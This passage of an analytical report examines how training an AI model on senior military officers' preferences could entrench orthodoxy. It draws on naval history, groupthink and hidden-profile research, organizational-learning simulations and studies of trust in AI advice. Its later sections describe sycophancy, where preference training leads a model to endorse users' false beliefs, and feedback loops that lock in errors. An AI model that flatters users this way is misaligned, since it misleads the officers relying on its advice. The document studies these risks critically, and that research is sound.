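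Morison thought that some officials honestly disbelieved the figures, and that others were protecting equipment they had designed or a way of life they knew. He compared them with experienced steelworkers. In the 1860s and early 1870s, ten American companies adopted the new Bessemer process, and nine of them brought in British workmen who already knew it. Those nine led at first, but by the end of the 1870s the tenth, Cambria, was well ahead, because the Pennsylvania farm boys it had trained accepted each improvement while the British experts resisted. One company's success could have had other causes, but it is a useful warning that experience with a method can make people resist improvements to it.

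The gunfire case supports Posen, since Roosevelt had to intervene and Sims fits the role of maverick well. Morison agreed with the naval strategist Alfred Mahan that no military service can reform itself. But what happened next fits Rosen, because gunnery officers, who had once counted for little, became some of the most powerful people on a ship after 1903, and this soon affected promotions. Roosevelt began the change, and the new career prospects gave ambitious officers a reason to continue it.

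A model might have prolonged the Bureau's mistake, but only under certain conditions. It could not have changed the scores at target practice, and an officer who had watched Scott's ship fire would have had good reason to ignore the model. The danger would have been greater in Washington. If Roosevelt had asked the Navy's model about Sims's claim instead of sending for Sims, he would have received the Bureau's opinion again, with nothing to identify it as the Bureau's.

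### The same experiment on aircraft carriers

Sims later helped create the next orthodoxy. In 1906, according to War on the Rocks, he soundly defeated Mahan in a published debate about whether battleships should carry only big guns. Mahan was far more eminent, so a panel that deferred to reputation would have sided with him. The big-gun battleship became the centre of the fleet, and commanding one became the obvious route to senior rank for the next generation of officers.

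Battleship admirals first came to approve of aircraft because they helped aim the guns. In February 1919 the battleship Texas fired at long range while an observer in an aircraft radioed corrections. One officer estimated that this could make the guns as much as 200 percent more effective, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Implications of the System*. The Naval War College soon ran its war games on the assumption that spotting from the air worked. A senior officer in the early 1920s could therefore be enthusiastic about aircraft and still think of them as aids to gunnery.

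Some senior officers went further. Sims, by then an admiral, was president of the Naval War College after the First World War and came to see the carrier as the capital ship of the future. *Transformation and Innovation*, a study of the 1920s and 1930s, reports that war games at the college produced a doctrine for carriers before the Navy had any in operation. From 1921 Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain, ran the new Bureau of Aeronautics and worked to give aviators good careers. In 1926 Congress reserved command of carriers for officers with aviation qualifications.

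Here, admirals supported the better view and recorded it in war-game reports and public testimony. This is Rosen's strongest case, because respected senior officers sponsored naval aviation and promotions followed. It doesn't fit his argument perfectly, since the law that secured those promotions came from civilians. The sponsors also didn't convert the whole Navy, which kept building battleships. Military Strategy Magazine dates the end of the battleship programme to the aftermath of the Battle of Midway in June 1942.

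It is also harder to say who was right at any given date. The aircraft of 1925 had short ranges and carried light bombs, so an admiral who expected battleships to decide a war that year had a reasonable case. His case weakened as aircraft improved during the 1930s. Exercises didn't settle the matter either. An aviator and a battleship captain could both have cited the carrier Saratoga's mock raid on the Panama Canal in 1929. The umpires credited her aircraft with wrecking the locks, but they also ruled that the ship was sunk later that day.

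Suppose 100 admirals had rated pairs of fleet plans in 1925. Seventy preferred plans in which carriers scouted and spotted for the battleships, and 30 preferred plans in which carriers struck first. With the same penalty and a reference model that favored neither kind of plan, a model trained on their ratings would have proposed that carriers strike first about once in 4,800 requests. Its usual advice would have been defensible in 1925 but poor by 1941. Retraining it every few years would have helped as aviators rose in rank, unless officers had meanwhile learned their views of carriers from the model.

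The Navy kept the minority view alive through organizations that didn't depend on a majority of admirals. Moffett had a bureau and a budget, the War College had its games, and young aviators had a place to work. Another article in Military Strategy Magazine describes carrier aviation as a new tool that the institution had to learn to use gradually. A single model trained on the pooled choices of all the admirals would have had nothing like Moffett's bureau to preserve the minority view. A model trained only on officers at the War College and the Bureau of Aeronautics might have recommended carrier strikes years early. Both groups would have been senior, so an army that decides to train on "senior judgment" still has to choose which senior officers to use.

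### The cases that nobody remembers

Both naval cases are famous because of how they ended, so they can't show how often senior officers are wrong. The research has the same weakness, since Kuo quotes Grissom's finding that scholars study a reform as an innovation only if it made a force more effective. Rosen looked for clear-cut harmful innovations in the American armed forces and reported none, but Kuo's later examples include two American comparisons. Historians also have little reason to write about senior officers who correctly ignored a junior officer's bad idea.

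Rejecting new ideas may be right most of the time and still be a bad policy. Suppose officers send a bureau 100 radical proposals in a decade, and 5 of them would work. A panel that rejects all 100 is right 95 times, and a model that copied the panel would score 95 percent on a test of correct verdicts. But if one of the five would improve gunnery as much as continuous-aim firing did, rejecting it could harm the navy more than the 95 correct rejections helped.

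A fairer historical test would start with every gunnery proposal the Bureau received over about twenty years, including the forgotten ones. Researchers would remove the names and ranks, use later evidence to work out which proposals had merit, and compare those findings with the verdicts of officers at different ranks. They would also record which proposals got a proper trial. The Bureau had good reason to doubt Sims, who claimed extraordinary results and had already told Washington that the Navy's newest battleship was worthless. Its serious mistake was to test his claim in a navy yard when it could have used a ship.

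Preference training could easily miss that distinction. A rater choosing between the old drill and the new gears cannot ask for a week of trials at sea unless the model offered that as one of the two answers.

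## Does groupthink research apply to a panel of raters?

Groupthink theory describes a close-knit group that talks itself into a bad decision, so it doesn't directly fit colonels who each rate plans alone. It becomes relevant when the colonels meet to agree on standards, follow a common scoring guide, see one another's rank or settle disputed picks. The theory as a whole has done badly in tests, but research supports two narrower findings that matter for raters. Leaders who announce a preference early limit the discussion, and groups talk mostly about facts everyone already knows.

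### What Janis claimed

After the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, President Kennedy asked, "How could we have been so stupid?" In *Groupthink*, the Yale psychologist Janis blamed the way Kennedy's advisers worked together. He pointed out that they were among the ablest people in American government, so stupidity couldn't be the explanation.

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) describes Janis's groupthink model as a causal chain. Certain preconditions make members seek agreement, which leads to eight symptoms, then seven defects in the decision, and finally a low chance of success.

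The one indispensable precondition for groupthink is cohesion, meaning that members are strongly attached to the group. Janis thought cohesion did harm only in combination with other conditions. Some are faults in the organization: the group is cut off from outsiders, lacks a tradition of impartial leadership or methodical procedure, and has members with similar backgrounds and ideologies. Others come from stress: the group faces an outside threat and sees little hope of improving on the leader's solution, or its confidence is low because of recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma.

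The table gives an invented example of each symptom, from a staff planning a river crossing.

| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Nobody doubts that the bridge will survive |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Nobody asks about the village beside the crossing site |
| Collective rationalization | The staff explain away reports that drones sank the last two bridges |
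| Stereotypes of the enemy | "They're too disorganized to react before dawn" |
| Self-censorship | The engineer keeps her doubts to herself |
| Illusion of unanimity | The commander takes her silence for agreement |
| Pressure on dissenters | The chief of staff tells a captain who likes Plan B to be a team player |
| Self-appointed "mindguards" | An aide keeps a worrying report from the commander |

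A group suffering from groupthink considers too few options and too few objectives. It doesn't examine the risks of its preferred option or reconsider options it has rejected. It searches poorly for information, interprets it selectively, and makes no contingency plan. Janis later insisted that groupthink requires practically all of the symptoms, not just a few, along with the preconditions and these defects in decision-making.

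Janis built the theory of groupthink on four American decisions. One was the decision by Admiral Kimmel and his advisers at Pearl Harbor in 1941 to concentrate on training despite warnings of a possible Japanese attack. The others were the decision to cross into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs, and the escalation in Vietnam from 1964 to 1967. He contrasted these with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. In 1982 he added the Watergate cover-up, which he considered his best example.

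### Which parts survived testing

Most groupthink experiments give small groups of students a problem to solve in about half an hour, and vary how cohesive the group is or how the leader behaves. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews eleven laboratory studies. In one of them, Matie Flowers (1977) asked teams to decide what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Teams whose leaders held back their own opinion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were friends or strangers made no difference.

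In Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, teams decided the order in which a company should lay off six employees. When directive leaders stated their preferred answer early, the teams discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's, although members privately agreed with it less. Contrary to Janis, members of the less cohesive teams held back more of what they knew. A meta-analysis of nine experiments found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions. People who are secure in a group may find it easier to disagree.

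Aldag and Fuller object that the finding on leaders is close to true by definition, because a leader who discourages other options will hear fewer of them. Turner and Pratkanis (1998) add in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* that few experiments found worse decisions, which is the outcome that matters most. But the experiments could understate the effect of rank in an army, because a student risks nothing by contradicting another student, whereas a captain who contradicts a general may be passed over at the next promotion board.

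*Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues, 1992) was the most thorough historical test. As Esser describes it, the researchers used a standard set of statements to profile how historians had portrayed the groups behind ten decisions, then compared each profile with ideal types of groupthink and careful decision-making. The results matched Janis's verdict on all seven of his cases. Of the other three, the researchers classified Britain's appeasement of Hitler as groupthink, but not the attempts to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez* in 1975 and the American hostages in Iran in 1980. Faults in organization and procedure strongly predicted the drive for agreement, while cohesion and stress hardly did.

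This is respectable support for part of the theory, but the historians knew how each decision had turned out. People who know that a decision failed tend to describe the process behind it as bad. Roderick Kramer later examined declassified documents on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. According to Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, Kramer found evidence of politics, but not necessarily of groupthink.

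The reviewers read much the same evidence but reached different conclusions. Aldag and Fuller found little support for the full model and proposed a broader one. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years, none of which confirmed the whole causal chain. Esser thought it was too early to judge. Won-Woo Park later ran what Rose considered the most ambitious experiment, testing 23 of the theory's predictions on 64 student groups. According to Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, two results matched the predictions and seven went significantly the opposite way. That makes the theory hard to defend as Janis stated it. The parts about leadership and procedure remain useful, but cohesion looks like a poor warning sign.

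In 2005, Robert Baron agreed that the evidence had largely failed to support the theory's bolder predictions, but he argued that the symptoms occur in a far wider range of groups than Janis imagined. In his view, people suppress doubts and drift towards agreement even without a crisis or close friendships, if they identify with the group, it has clear norms and they feel unsure of their own judgment. If he is right, an army can't protect a panel from groupthink by choosing colonels who barely know one another. It would also be harder to blame any particular failure on groupthink, because groups that decide well would show many of the same symptoms.

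### Facts that only one person knows

A separate line of research has produced much firmer results. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, by Stasser and Titus (1985), groups of students read about election candidates and chose one. When every member had all the facts, 83 percent of the groups chose the best candidate, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, fewer than 20 percent of the groups chose that candidate. Psychologists call this division of facts a hidden profile.

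Suppose three officers are choosing between two plans for a river crossing. They all know Plan A's three advantages. Plan B has four advantages. All three officers know one of them, and each officer also knows a different one of the other three. Each officer therefore counts three advantages for Plan A and two for Plan B, and prefers Plan A. If they pooled what they knew, they would count four for Plan B and three for Plan A.

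Discussion often fails to correct this, partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a chance c of mentioning it, and k people know it, the chance that somebody mentions it is 1 − (1 − c)^k. With c at 30 percent, a group of six will hear a fact they all know 88 percent of the time and a fact that only one of them knows 30 percent of the time. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) mention in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* another cause, which is that people best remember the facts that favour the option they already prefer.

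Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis, *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, pooled 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more of the facts that every member had than of the unshared ones, by about two standard deviations, which is a very large effect in psychology. Groups with a hidden profile, where the unshared facts change the answer, were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everybody had all the facts. But researchers designed these problems to work that way, and nobody knows how often real military decisions are like that.

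Some conditions help groups use information that not every member has. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that only the amount of unshared information a group discussed affected the quality of its decision, so repeating shared facts wasted time but did not otherwise harm the decision. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, groups trying to solve a murder mystery with clues divided among their members did better if they believed the evidence was enough to identify the culprit. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that when critical clues were unshared, groups containing people who knew one another did better than groups of strangers. The acquaintances pooled what they knew, while the strangers tended to add up their opinions. This is further evidence against treating cohesion as the danger.

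### Iraq's supposed weapons

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush claimed there was evidence of 500 tons of chemical agents and of mobile laboratories for biological weapons, according to Central New Mexico Community College's *Groupthink and Presidential Decision Making*. Inspectors found no such stockpiles or laboratories after the invasion. In July 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the intelligence agencies had collectively presumed that Iraq had active and growing weapons programs, and called this a "group think" dynamic. It said analysts had treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive and played down contrary evidence, and that the agencies hadn't used their own procedures for challenging assumptions.

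The political scientist Robert Jervis objected that Janis's theory is about small, cohesive groups, and that no such group had produced the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Analysts in several American agencies held that belief, and so did foreign intelligence services, including those of governments that opposed the war. Jervis argued that the belief was plausible given Saddam Hussein's record, and that analysts interpreted new evidence in light of it without noticing how much of their confidence came from that initial assumption.

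Jervis's case against the word "groupthink" is stronger than the committee's case for it. The agencies didn't suppress all dissent. The October 2002 estimate recorded that the State Department's analysts doubted the nuclear claims, and that specialists at the Energy Department thought some aluminium tubes were unsuitable for enriching uranium. Aldag complains that people often use "groupthink" for any process that comes before a bad outcome, and the committee came close to doing so. But the committee's description of the mistake is compatible with Jervis's.

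Unshared information also played a part. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that some intelligence officers seriously doubted the main source on the mobile laboratories, a defector code-named Curveball, but that their doubts didn't reach the policymakers who relied on his claims.

A panel of colonels resembles the Iraq analysts more than it resembles Kennedy's advisers. The analysts worked in different buildings, but many reached the same wrong answer because they started from similar assumptions and saw much of the same evidence. An army that looked only for chairmen who bully the panel and captains who stay silent would miss this kind of error.

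### Raters who score alone

A colonel who compares two plans alone can still underestimate the enemy or explain away a report about drones, but he can't pressure a dissenter, and he has little reason to hide his opinion if nobody else will see it.

How much private scoring protects the training data depends on why people agree. Esser reports that Clark McCauley reanalysed Janis's cases and found six groupthink decisions. In two, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some members went along in public without being convinced. In the other four, members had come to believe the group's view. Private scoring would have revealed the doubts in the first two cases, but in the other four it would only have recorded the belief more accurately. The same would happen with colonels who share a belief because of how the army selected them.

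Private scoring also fails to reveal a hidden profile. The three officers in the earlier example would each pick Plan A, and engineers would record a unanimous vote for the worse plan. An army could ask each rater to write down the main fact behind their choice, circulate those notes without names, and then have everybody rate the pair again. The officers would see Plan B's other advantages without a meeting.

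Few projects have raters work entirely on their own. OpenAI, for example, trained the contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

### Calibration meetings

In a calibration meeting, raters score the same few examples and discuss their differences until they apply the scale in the same way. The meeting can improve each rater's scores while making the panel's average worse. In the earlier example, colonels estimate how long engineers need to bridge a river, with a shared error of 10 minutes and individual scatter of 20 minutes. The table compares two invented meetings of these colonels, assuming that the remaining scatter is still independent.

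| | Shared error | Scatter | One colonel's typical error | Error of 25 colonels' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any meeting | 10 | 20 | 22.4 | 10.8 |
| After they reinforce a common belief | 12 | 5 | 13.0 | 12.0 |
| After one of them supplies a missing fact | 4 | 5 | 6.4 | 4.1 |

Both kinds of meeting leave the colonels in much closer agreement, so we can't tell from their agreement which kind took place. Training already averages over many picks, so reducing the scatter helps less than it seems.

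The middle row describes a realistic risk. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, people who learn that others agree with them grow more confident and then more extreme. Colonels who mildly prefer single-site crossings could leave the meeting firmly in favor of them.

To reduce that risk, the colonels should submit written scores before anyone speaks, and the engineers should keep those scores. The most senior person should speak last or not chair the meeting. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* reports that people mention more of what only they know if they try to recall the relevant facts beforehand, so each colonel could arrive with a short list. Janis recommended giving the same question to several independent groups. An army could easily do this with two calibration groups that never meet. If they settled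 on different standards, some of the agreement within each group would have come from its meeting. Rose notes that researchers have barely tested Janis's remedies, so an army should also include a few cases with known outcomes and check whether the colonels' accuracy rises along with their agreement.

### Scoring guides

A scoring guide can spread one person's belief to every rater without a meeting. If raters must reward plans that concentrate air defence, a colonel who disagrees may comply, and his pick will look like independent support. None of the groupthink experiments tested a scoring guide. The closest is a 1978 study by John Courtright, in which cohesive groups disagreed least when they were instructed that time was short and cooperation was necessary.

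Guides can also help, because working methodically is one of the better-supported protections against groupthink. Esser describes the jury in the drug trial of the carmaker John DeLorean, which had most of the preconditions for groupthink but none of the symptoms. The researchers who studied the case attributed this mainly to the jury's methodical approach.

The safest guide lists what raters should examine and leaves the verdict to them. "Check what happens if the enemy destroys half the bridges" prompts a colonel to think about losses, while "prefer a single well-defended site" gives him the answer. The form should also let him reject both plans or name something that neither considers. Engineers could measure the guide's effect by having some raters judge a sample of plans without it and comparing their picks with everyone else's.

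### Visible rank

Rank is a concern because teams in Leana's experiment accepted directive leaders' answers despite privately doubting them. Being visible to others can have a similar effect. Macmillan's *Social Influence*, a textbook chapter, notes that students who answer controversial questions by raising their hands agree with each other more than students who answer anonymously with electronic clickers.

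Rating software should therefore hide other people's scores until a colonel has submitted his own, and should never show him who wrote a plan or how a general rated it. If his superiors can look up his scores afterwards, he still has a reason to give the scores he thinks they would like.

However, complete anonymity would make raters less accountable. In a 1991 experiment that Esser describes, groups whose members expected to answer for the decision shared influence more equally and made better, less risky decisions, especially when each person was individually accountable. A later experiment found similar effects on how groups worked, but only among men. A reasonable compromise would be to hide raters' names from one another and from their commanders, and have each rater explain a random sample of picks to someone with no say in their promotion.

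### Settling disputed picks

When two raters disagree, a project has to decide what to record, and that decision can change the data more than any discussion does. Suppose 60 percent of colonels always prefer Plan A and the rest always prefer Plan B. If two randomly chosen colonels compare the plans, both pick A 36 percent of the time, both pick B 16 percent, and they disagree 48 percent.

| What happens to disputed pairs | Share of recorded picks for Plan A |
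|---|---|
| Engineers keep both picks | 60% |
| A third colonel breaks the tie | 65% |
| Engineers discard the pair | 69% |
| A general who prefers Plan A decides | 84% |

The general in the last row turned a modest majority into a large one, although he saw fewer than half the pairs. By the earlier formula, with β at 0.1 and a neutral reference model, a fully trained model would write Plan B about once in 59 requests if the engineers kept both picks, and about once in 16 million if the general decided.

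Making the two colonels talk until they agree may lead to worse decisions. Esser cites a 1993 study by Kameda and Sugimori in which groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority. If one colonel outranks the other, the unanimous answer may often be the senior officer's.

If two colonels pick different plans, it would be better to find out why before changing anything. If one misread a plan, he can correct his pick. If the scoring guide is ambiguous, the engineers can rewrite it and ask both to rate the pair again. If one colonel knows that the far bank floods in April, the other should hear about it and then rate the pair again alone. If both have read the plans properly, know the same facts and still disagree, the engineers should record both picks.

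## What happens when staff learn from a model trained on their seniors?

Staff who follow a model's advice will usually know more at first. But if they all adopt it quickly, few will keep the different views that could improve its next version. Simulations of organizations have produced this pattern since 1991, although they don't show how readily real officers would adopt the advice. Experiments suggest that soldiers often ignore AI advice, and that people trust a system more when it decides as they would. A model trained on colonels might therefore reinforce the views of officers who already agree with them more than it persuades those who don't.

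### March's simulation of mutual learning

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, the organization theorist James March (1991) simulated an organization with 50 members and 30 facts about the world. Each member starts out right, wrong or without an opinion on each fact, with equal probability, so the average member knows nothing useful. The organization also has a "code", which represents its official beliefs and procedures and starts out blank.

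In each round, a member who disagrees with the code about a fact switches to its belief with a fixed probability, which March calls the socialization rate. The code also learns from the members, but only from those who are right about more of the facts than it is. It tends to adopt the majority view in this "superior group", and a larger majority makes the change more likely.

Suppose ten members have more accurate beliefs than the code, and seven of them disagree with it about one fact while three agree, a margin of 4. If the code's learning rate is 0.5, the chance that the code's belief stays the same is 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6 percent. If the learning rate is 0.1, it is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66 percent.

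Nobody in the simulation observes the world. Knowledge improves because the code copies the better-informed members and every member copies the code, including its mistakes. Eventually the members' beliefs match the code on every fact, right or wrong, and nothing changes after that.

March ran each version 80 times. Final knowledge was by far the highest when the code learned quickly and members adopted its beliefs slowly. Quick adoption helps a member at once, because the code is more accurate than the average person. But the code can improve only by adopting beliefs from members who disagree with it. If a member is right where the code is wrong, and the code doesn't change, she has a 1 percent chance of still holding her correct belief after two rounds at a socialization rate of 0.9. At a rate of 0.1, the chance is 81 percent, so the code has much longer to learn from her.

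A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average learning rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement but the fast learners got most of the benefit, so, as March points out, nobody has an obvious personal reason to learn slowly.

### Where an army differs from the simulation

The simulation is like an army training a model on its colonels' choices and giving the model to its staffs, but each part of the comparison is only approximate.

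| In the simulation | In the army | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The code | The trained model | The code starts blank, while a language model has leanings from pretraining |
| The superior group | The senior raters | March's program picks members for accuracy, while an army picks raters by rank |
| The socialization rate | How readily staff adopt the model's advice | Officers also learn from exercises, wars and one another |
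| The code's learning rate | How closely each retraining follows the raters | The code can change every round, while an army might retrain once a year |

The most serious difference is in how the teachers are chosen. March's program contains all 30 right answers and uses them to decide whom the code should copy. An army with that information wouldn't need raters. His results therefore show that quick adoption does harm even when the teachers are well chosen. But officers, unlike March's members, can learn from a failed exercise without waiting for the model to change.

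Rodan's *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (2005) adapted March's program to include promotion by seniority. In some rounds, the program updated the code from members who had served longer than average, regardless of what they knew. This did little harm in a stable world, as long as the program still chose members for their knowledge in other rounds. Long-serving members had absorbed a fairly accurate code, so length of service was a rough but usable sign of knowledge. When seniority was the only criterion, the organization learned nothing, even in a stable world.

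Rodan then gave each fact a 1 percent chance of being reset at random in every round. Under these conditions, the organization learned steadily less as it relied more on seniority. Armies don't promote on length of service alone, but Rodan found that giving more weight to old successes also reduced learning, and that the loss grew as the world changed faster. An example of such a track record would be that of a colonel whose reputation rests on river crossings made before cheap drones.

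In the changing world, learning also fell sharply if the elite included people who knew no more than the code contained. By the same logic, a colonel is worth adding to the panel only if he has knowledge the model lacks, and such colonels may become harder to find as models improve.

### What newcomers add

March also tested a changing world, where each fact had a 2 percent chance of reversing each round. When nobody joined or left, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to chance. The members had come to agree with the code, so when the world changed, too few of them held a different belief that might now be right. When each member had a 10 percent chance per round of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs, the code stayed moderately accurate.

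The newcomers knew less than the people they replaced. They helped because the code already contained most of what the old-timers knew, while a newcomer was occasionally right where the code was wrong. March warned that recruits whose beliefs were already close to the code would be much less useful. Lieutenants attend the army's schools before they join a staff, and if those schools teach with the model, the lieutenants will arrive with many beliefs they learned from it.

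Rodan's results suggest that quick adoption of the code is harmful only when turnover brings in too few new ideas. Once more than about 3 percent of members left each round in a stable world, or 10 percent in a changing one, organizations learned more when their members adopted the code quickly than when they adopted it slowly. These rates can't be compared with an army's annual turnover, because a round has no fixed length.

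New ideas can also come from experiments. Rodan let members change their beliefs at random, and found that a moderate amount of this "foolishness" worked better than any restricted kind. Experiments did almost no good if members adopted the code quickly and could experiment only where it had no position, because the code soon had a position on nearly everything. In one version, the rules allowed only about 1 attempt in 150. An army would have the same problem if it let staffs try their own ideas only on questions the model couldn't answer.

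### Do people trust a model that decides as they do?

March and Rodan simply set the rate at which members adopted the code. The closest evidence on how real military staff respond to a model that resembles them comes from DARPA's In the Moment program, which matches software to individual medics' priorities. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report how 64 military medical staff judged AI systems that matched their priorities closely, matched them poorly, or had not been adjusted.

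Trust rose with similarity, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate decisions to either the matching AI or the unadjusted one, they chose the matching one 85 percent of the time. The two figures are compatible because people with only a slight preference for the matching AI could still choose it when they had to pick one.

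These cases had no single right answer, so choosing the similar AI was not a mistake, and the results can't show whether medics would follow such a system when it was wrong. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) comes closer to testing this, using prediction tasks and varying the decision aids' accuracy and how closely their decisions resembled human ones. People perceived the human-like aids as more accurate and useful.

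If the same holds for battle plans, a model trained on colonels' judgment will appeal most to officers who already think like colonels. A captain who favours four crossing sites would have less reason to trust it.

People don't always want an adviser who agrees with them, though. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas and three AI advisers. One adviser shared the participant's values but reached the opposite decision. For example, if a participant who put family first had to choose between a promotion and more time with their children, this adviser would recommend the promotion because the extra money would help support the children.

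Participants chose this kind of adviser 40 percent of the time, about 8 percentage points more often than one that shared both their values and their decision. The preference weakened when they considered the advisers for new tasks. They rejected every adviser in 12 percent of choices when they would only consult the adviser, but in 38 percent when it would act on their behalf.

The medics may have preferred a similar AI partly because the researchers asked about handing over decisions. An officer who only wants a second opinion might prefer a model that shares his aims but recommends a different plan. Park and colleagues' result is a reason to test this with officers, but it isn't evidence of what officers would do, because the study was of civilians with personal dilemmas.

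### How often people follow wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin measured reliance on AI among 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

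In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

The cadets also rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, almost the same rate as the public. This suggests that they don't readily adopt AI advice, but the figure is probably too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which a cadet had already given the AI's answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an answer can reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

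Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, but the researchers had randomized whether the advice was right, so the description was no guide to its accuracy in this experiment. Captains might respond the same way if their army told them that a model contained the judgment of its best colonels. Kahn and colleagues also warn that procedures could require soldiers to trust a system more than it deserves.

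The results may not apply to the rest of the force. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, Horowitz says that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Participants could also check their answers easily by comparing the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, but a captain has no similar guide for checking a plan to cross a river.

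Other military studies found resistance too. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced their distrust and made them consider the recommendations more carefully. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of battlefield decisions and concluded that people may sometimes give such a system's output no weight.

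Evidence from other settings suggests that staff would defer to such a model. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes a comparison of flight crews with automated cues and crews using a paper checklist. When the automated cues were wrong, crews followed them more often and talked less with one another before acting. This is a particular concern for a planning staff, whose members are supposed to catch one another's mistakes. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong.

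The range is too wide for one figure to describe officers in general. Reliance seems to depend on how easily people can check the advice, what is at stake, and what others have told them about the system. River-crossing plans are hard to check, so officers are more likely to defer to the advice, but they may also be more cautious because lives depend on the plans.

### When the model agrees with the person asking

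A captain who asks, "I'm planning a single crossing site, is that sound?" has already revealed which answer he hopes for. Researchers call a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated belief, even a false one, sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when preference training increases it. (RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for preference training with a reward model.)

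Their proof divides the possible answers into those that agree with the user's false belief and those that correct it. In terms of the penalty strength β and an answer's score r, the result is

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers)

If training is very light, whether it makes the model more agreeable depends only on whether answers that agree score higher on average than answers that correct. Raters give the scores, so the model becomes more agreeable if they prefer agreement to correction on balance.

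Stronger training can reverse the direction. Suppose the reference model agrees with the captain half the time, using ten equally common answers, and corrects him the other half with a single answer. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 55 percent of the time. The tenth promises that the enemy can't hit the bridge, and 95 percent of raters prefer the correction to that. By the Bradley–Terry formula, each of the nine scores 0.2 above the correction and the tenth scores 2.9 below it.

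The average agreeing answer then scores about 0.11 below the correction, so very light training makes the model slightly less agreeable. But at β = 0.1, the fully trained model agrees 87 percent of the time. It has dropped the outrageous answer and kept the nine mildly flattering ones. Raters who catch only the worst flattery may therefore still produce a model that flatters.

Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong guess. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, answers that agreed with the guess scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement with the wrong guess on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

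One possible cause is that raters share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and call it "self-agreement". Colonels who believe in single crossing sites would reward the model for agreeing with a captain who does too, and for "correcting" a captain who wants four sites, so the model would spread the orthodoxy. If the colonels instead rewarded any answer that supported the person asking, the model would tell both captains they were right, and the second captain would continue to doubt the orthodoxy.

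Even the second model could entrench the orthodoxy by making captains who already hold it more confident. According to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, Princeton researchers found in February 2026 that talking to a popular chatbot had much the same effect as seeing only confirming evidence. People became more confident but got no closer to the truth. An army could test which kind of model it has by asking about the same river twice, once as a captain who favours a single site and once as one who favours four.

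### When raters learn from the model they train

Colonels who rate the model may also use it in their own work. Its next version would then learn partly from opinions the previous version had shaped. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modeled this loop mathematically to find out when a group would settle permanently on a false belief.

In a hypothetical example, 100 officers and one AI model estimate how long a bridge survives under drone attack. The officers keep taking measurements whose errors are purely random, so on their own they would eventually reach the right figure. Each round, the AI combines their estimates and reports the result, and each officer combines the report with her own measurements. She mistakenly treats the report as independent evidence when it already includes her earlier estimate, so she counts that estimate twice and becomes too confident.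 The AI then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to the other officers.

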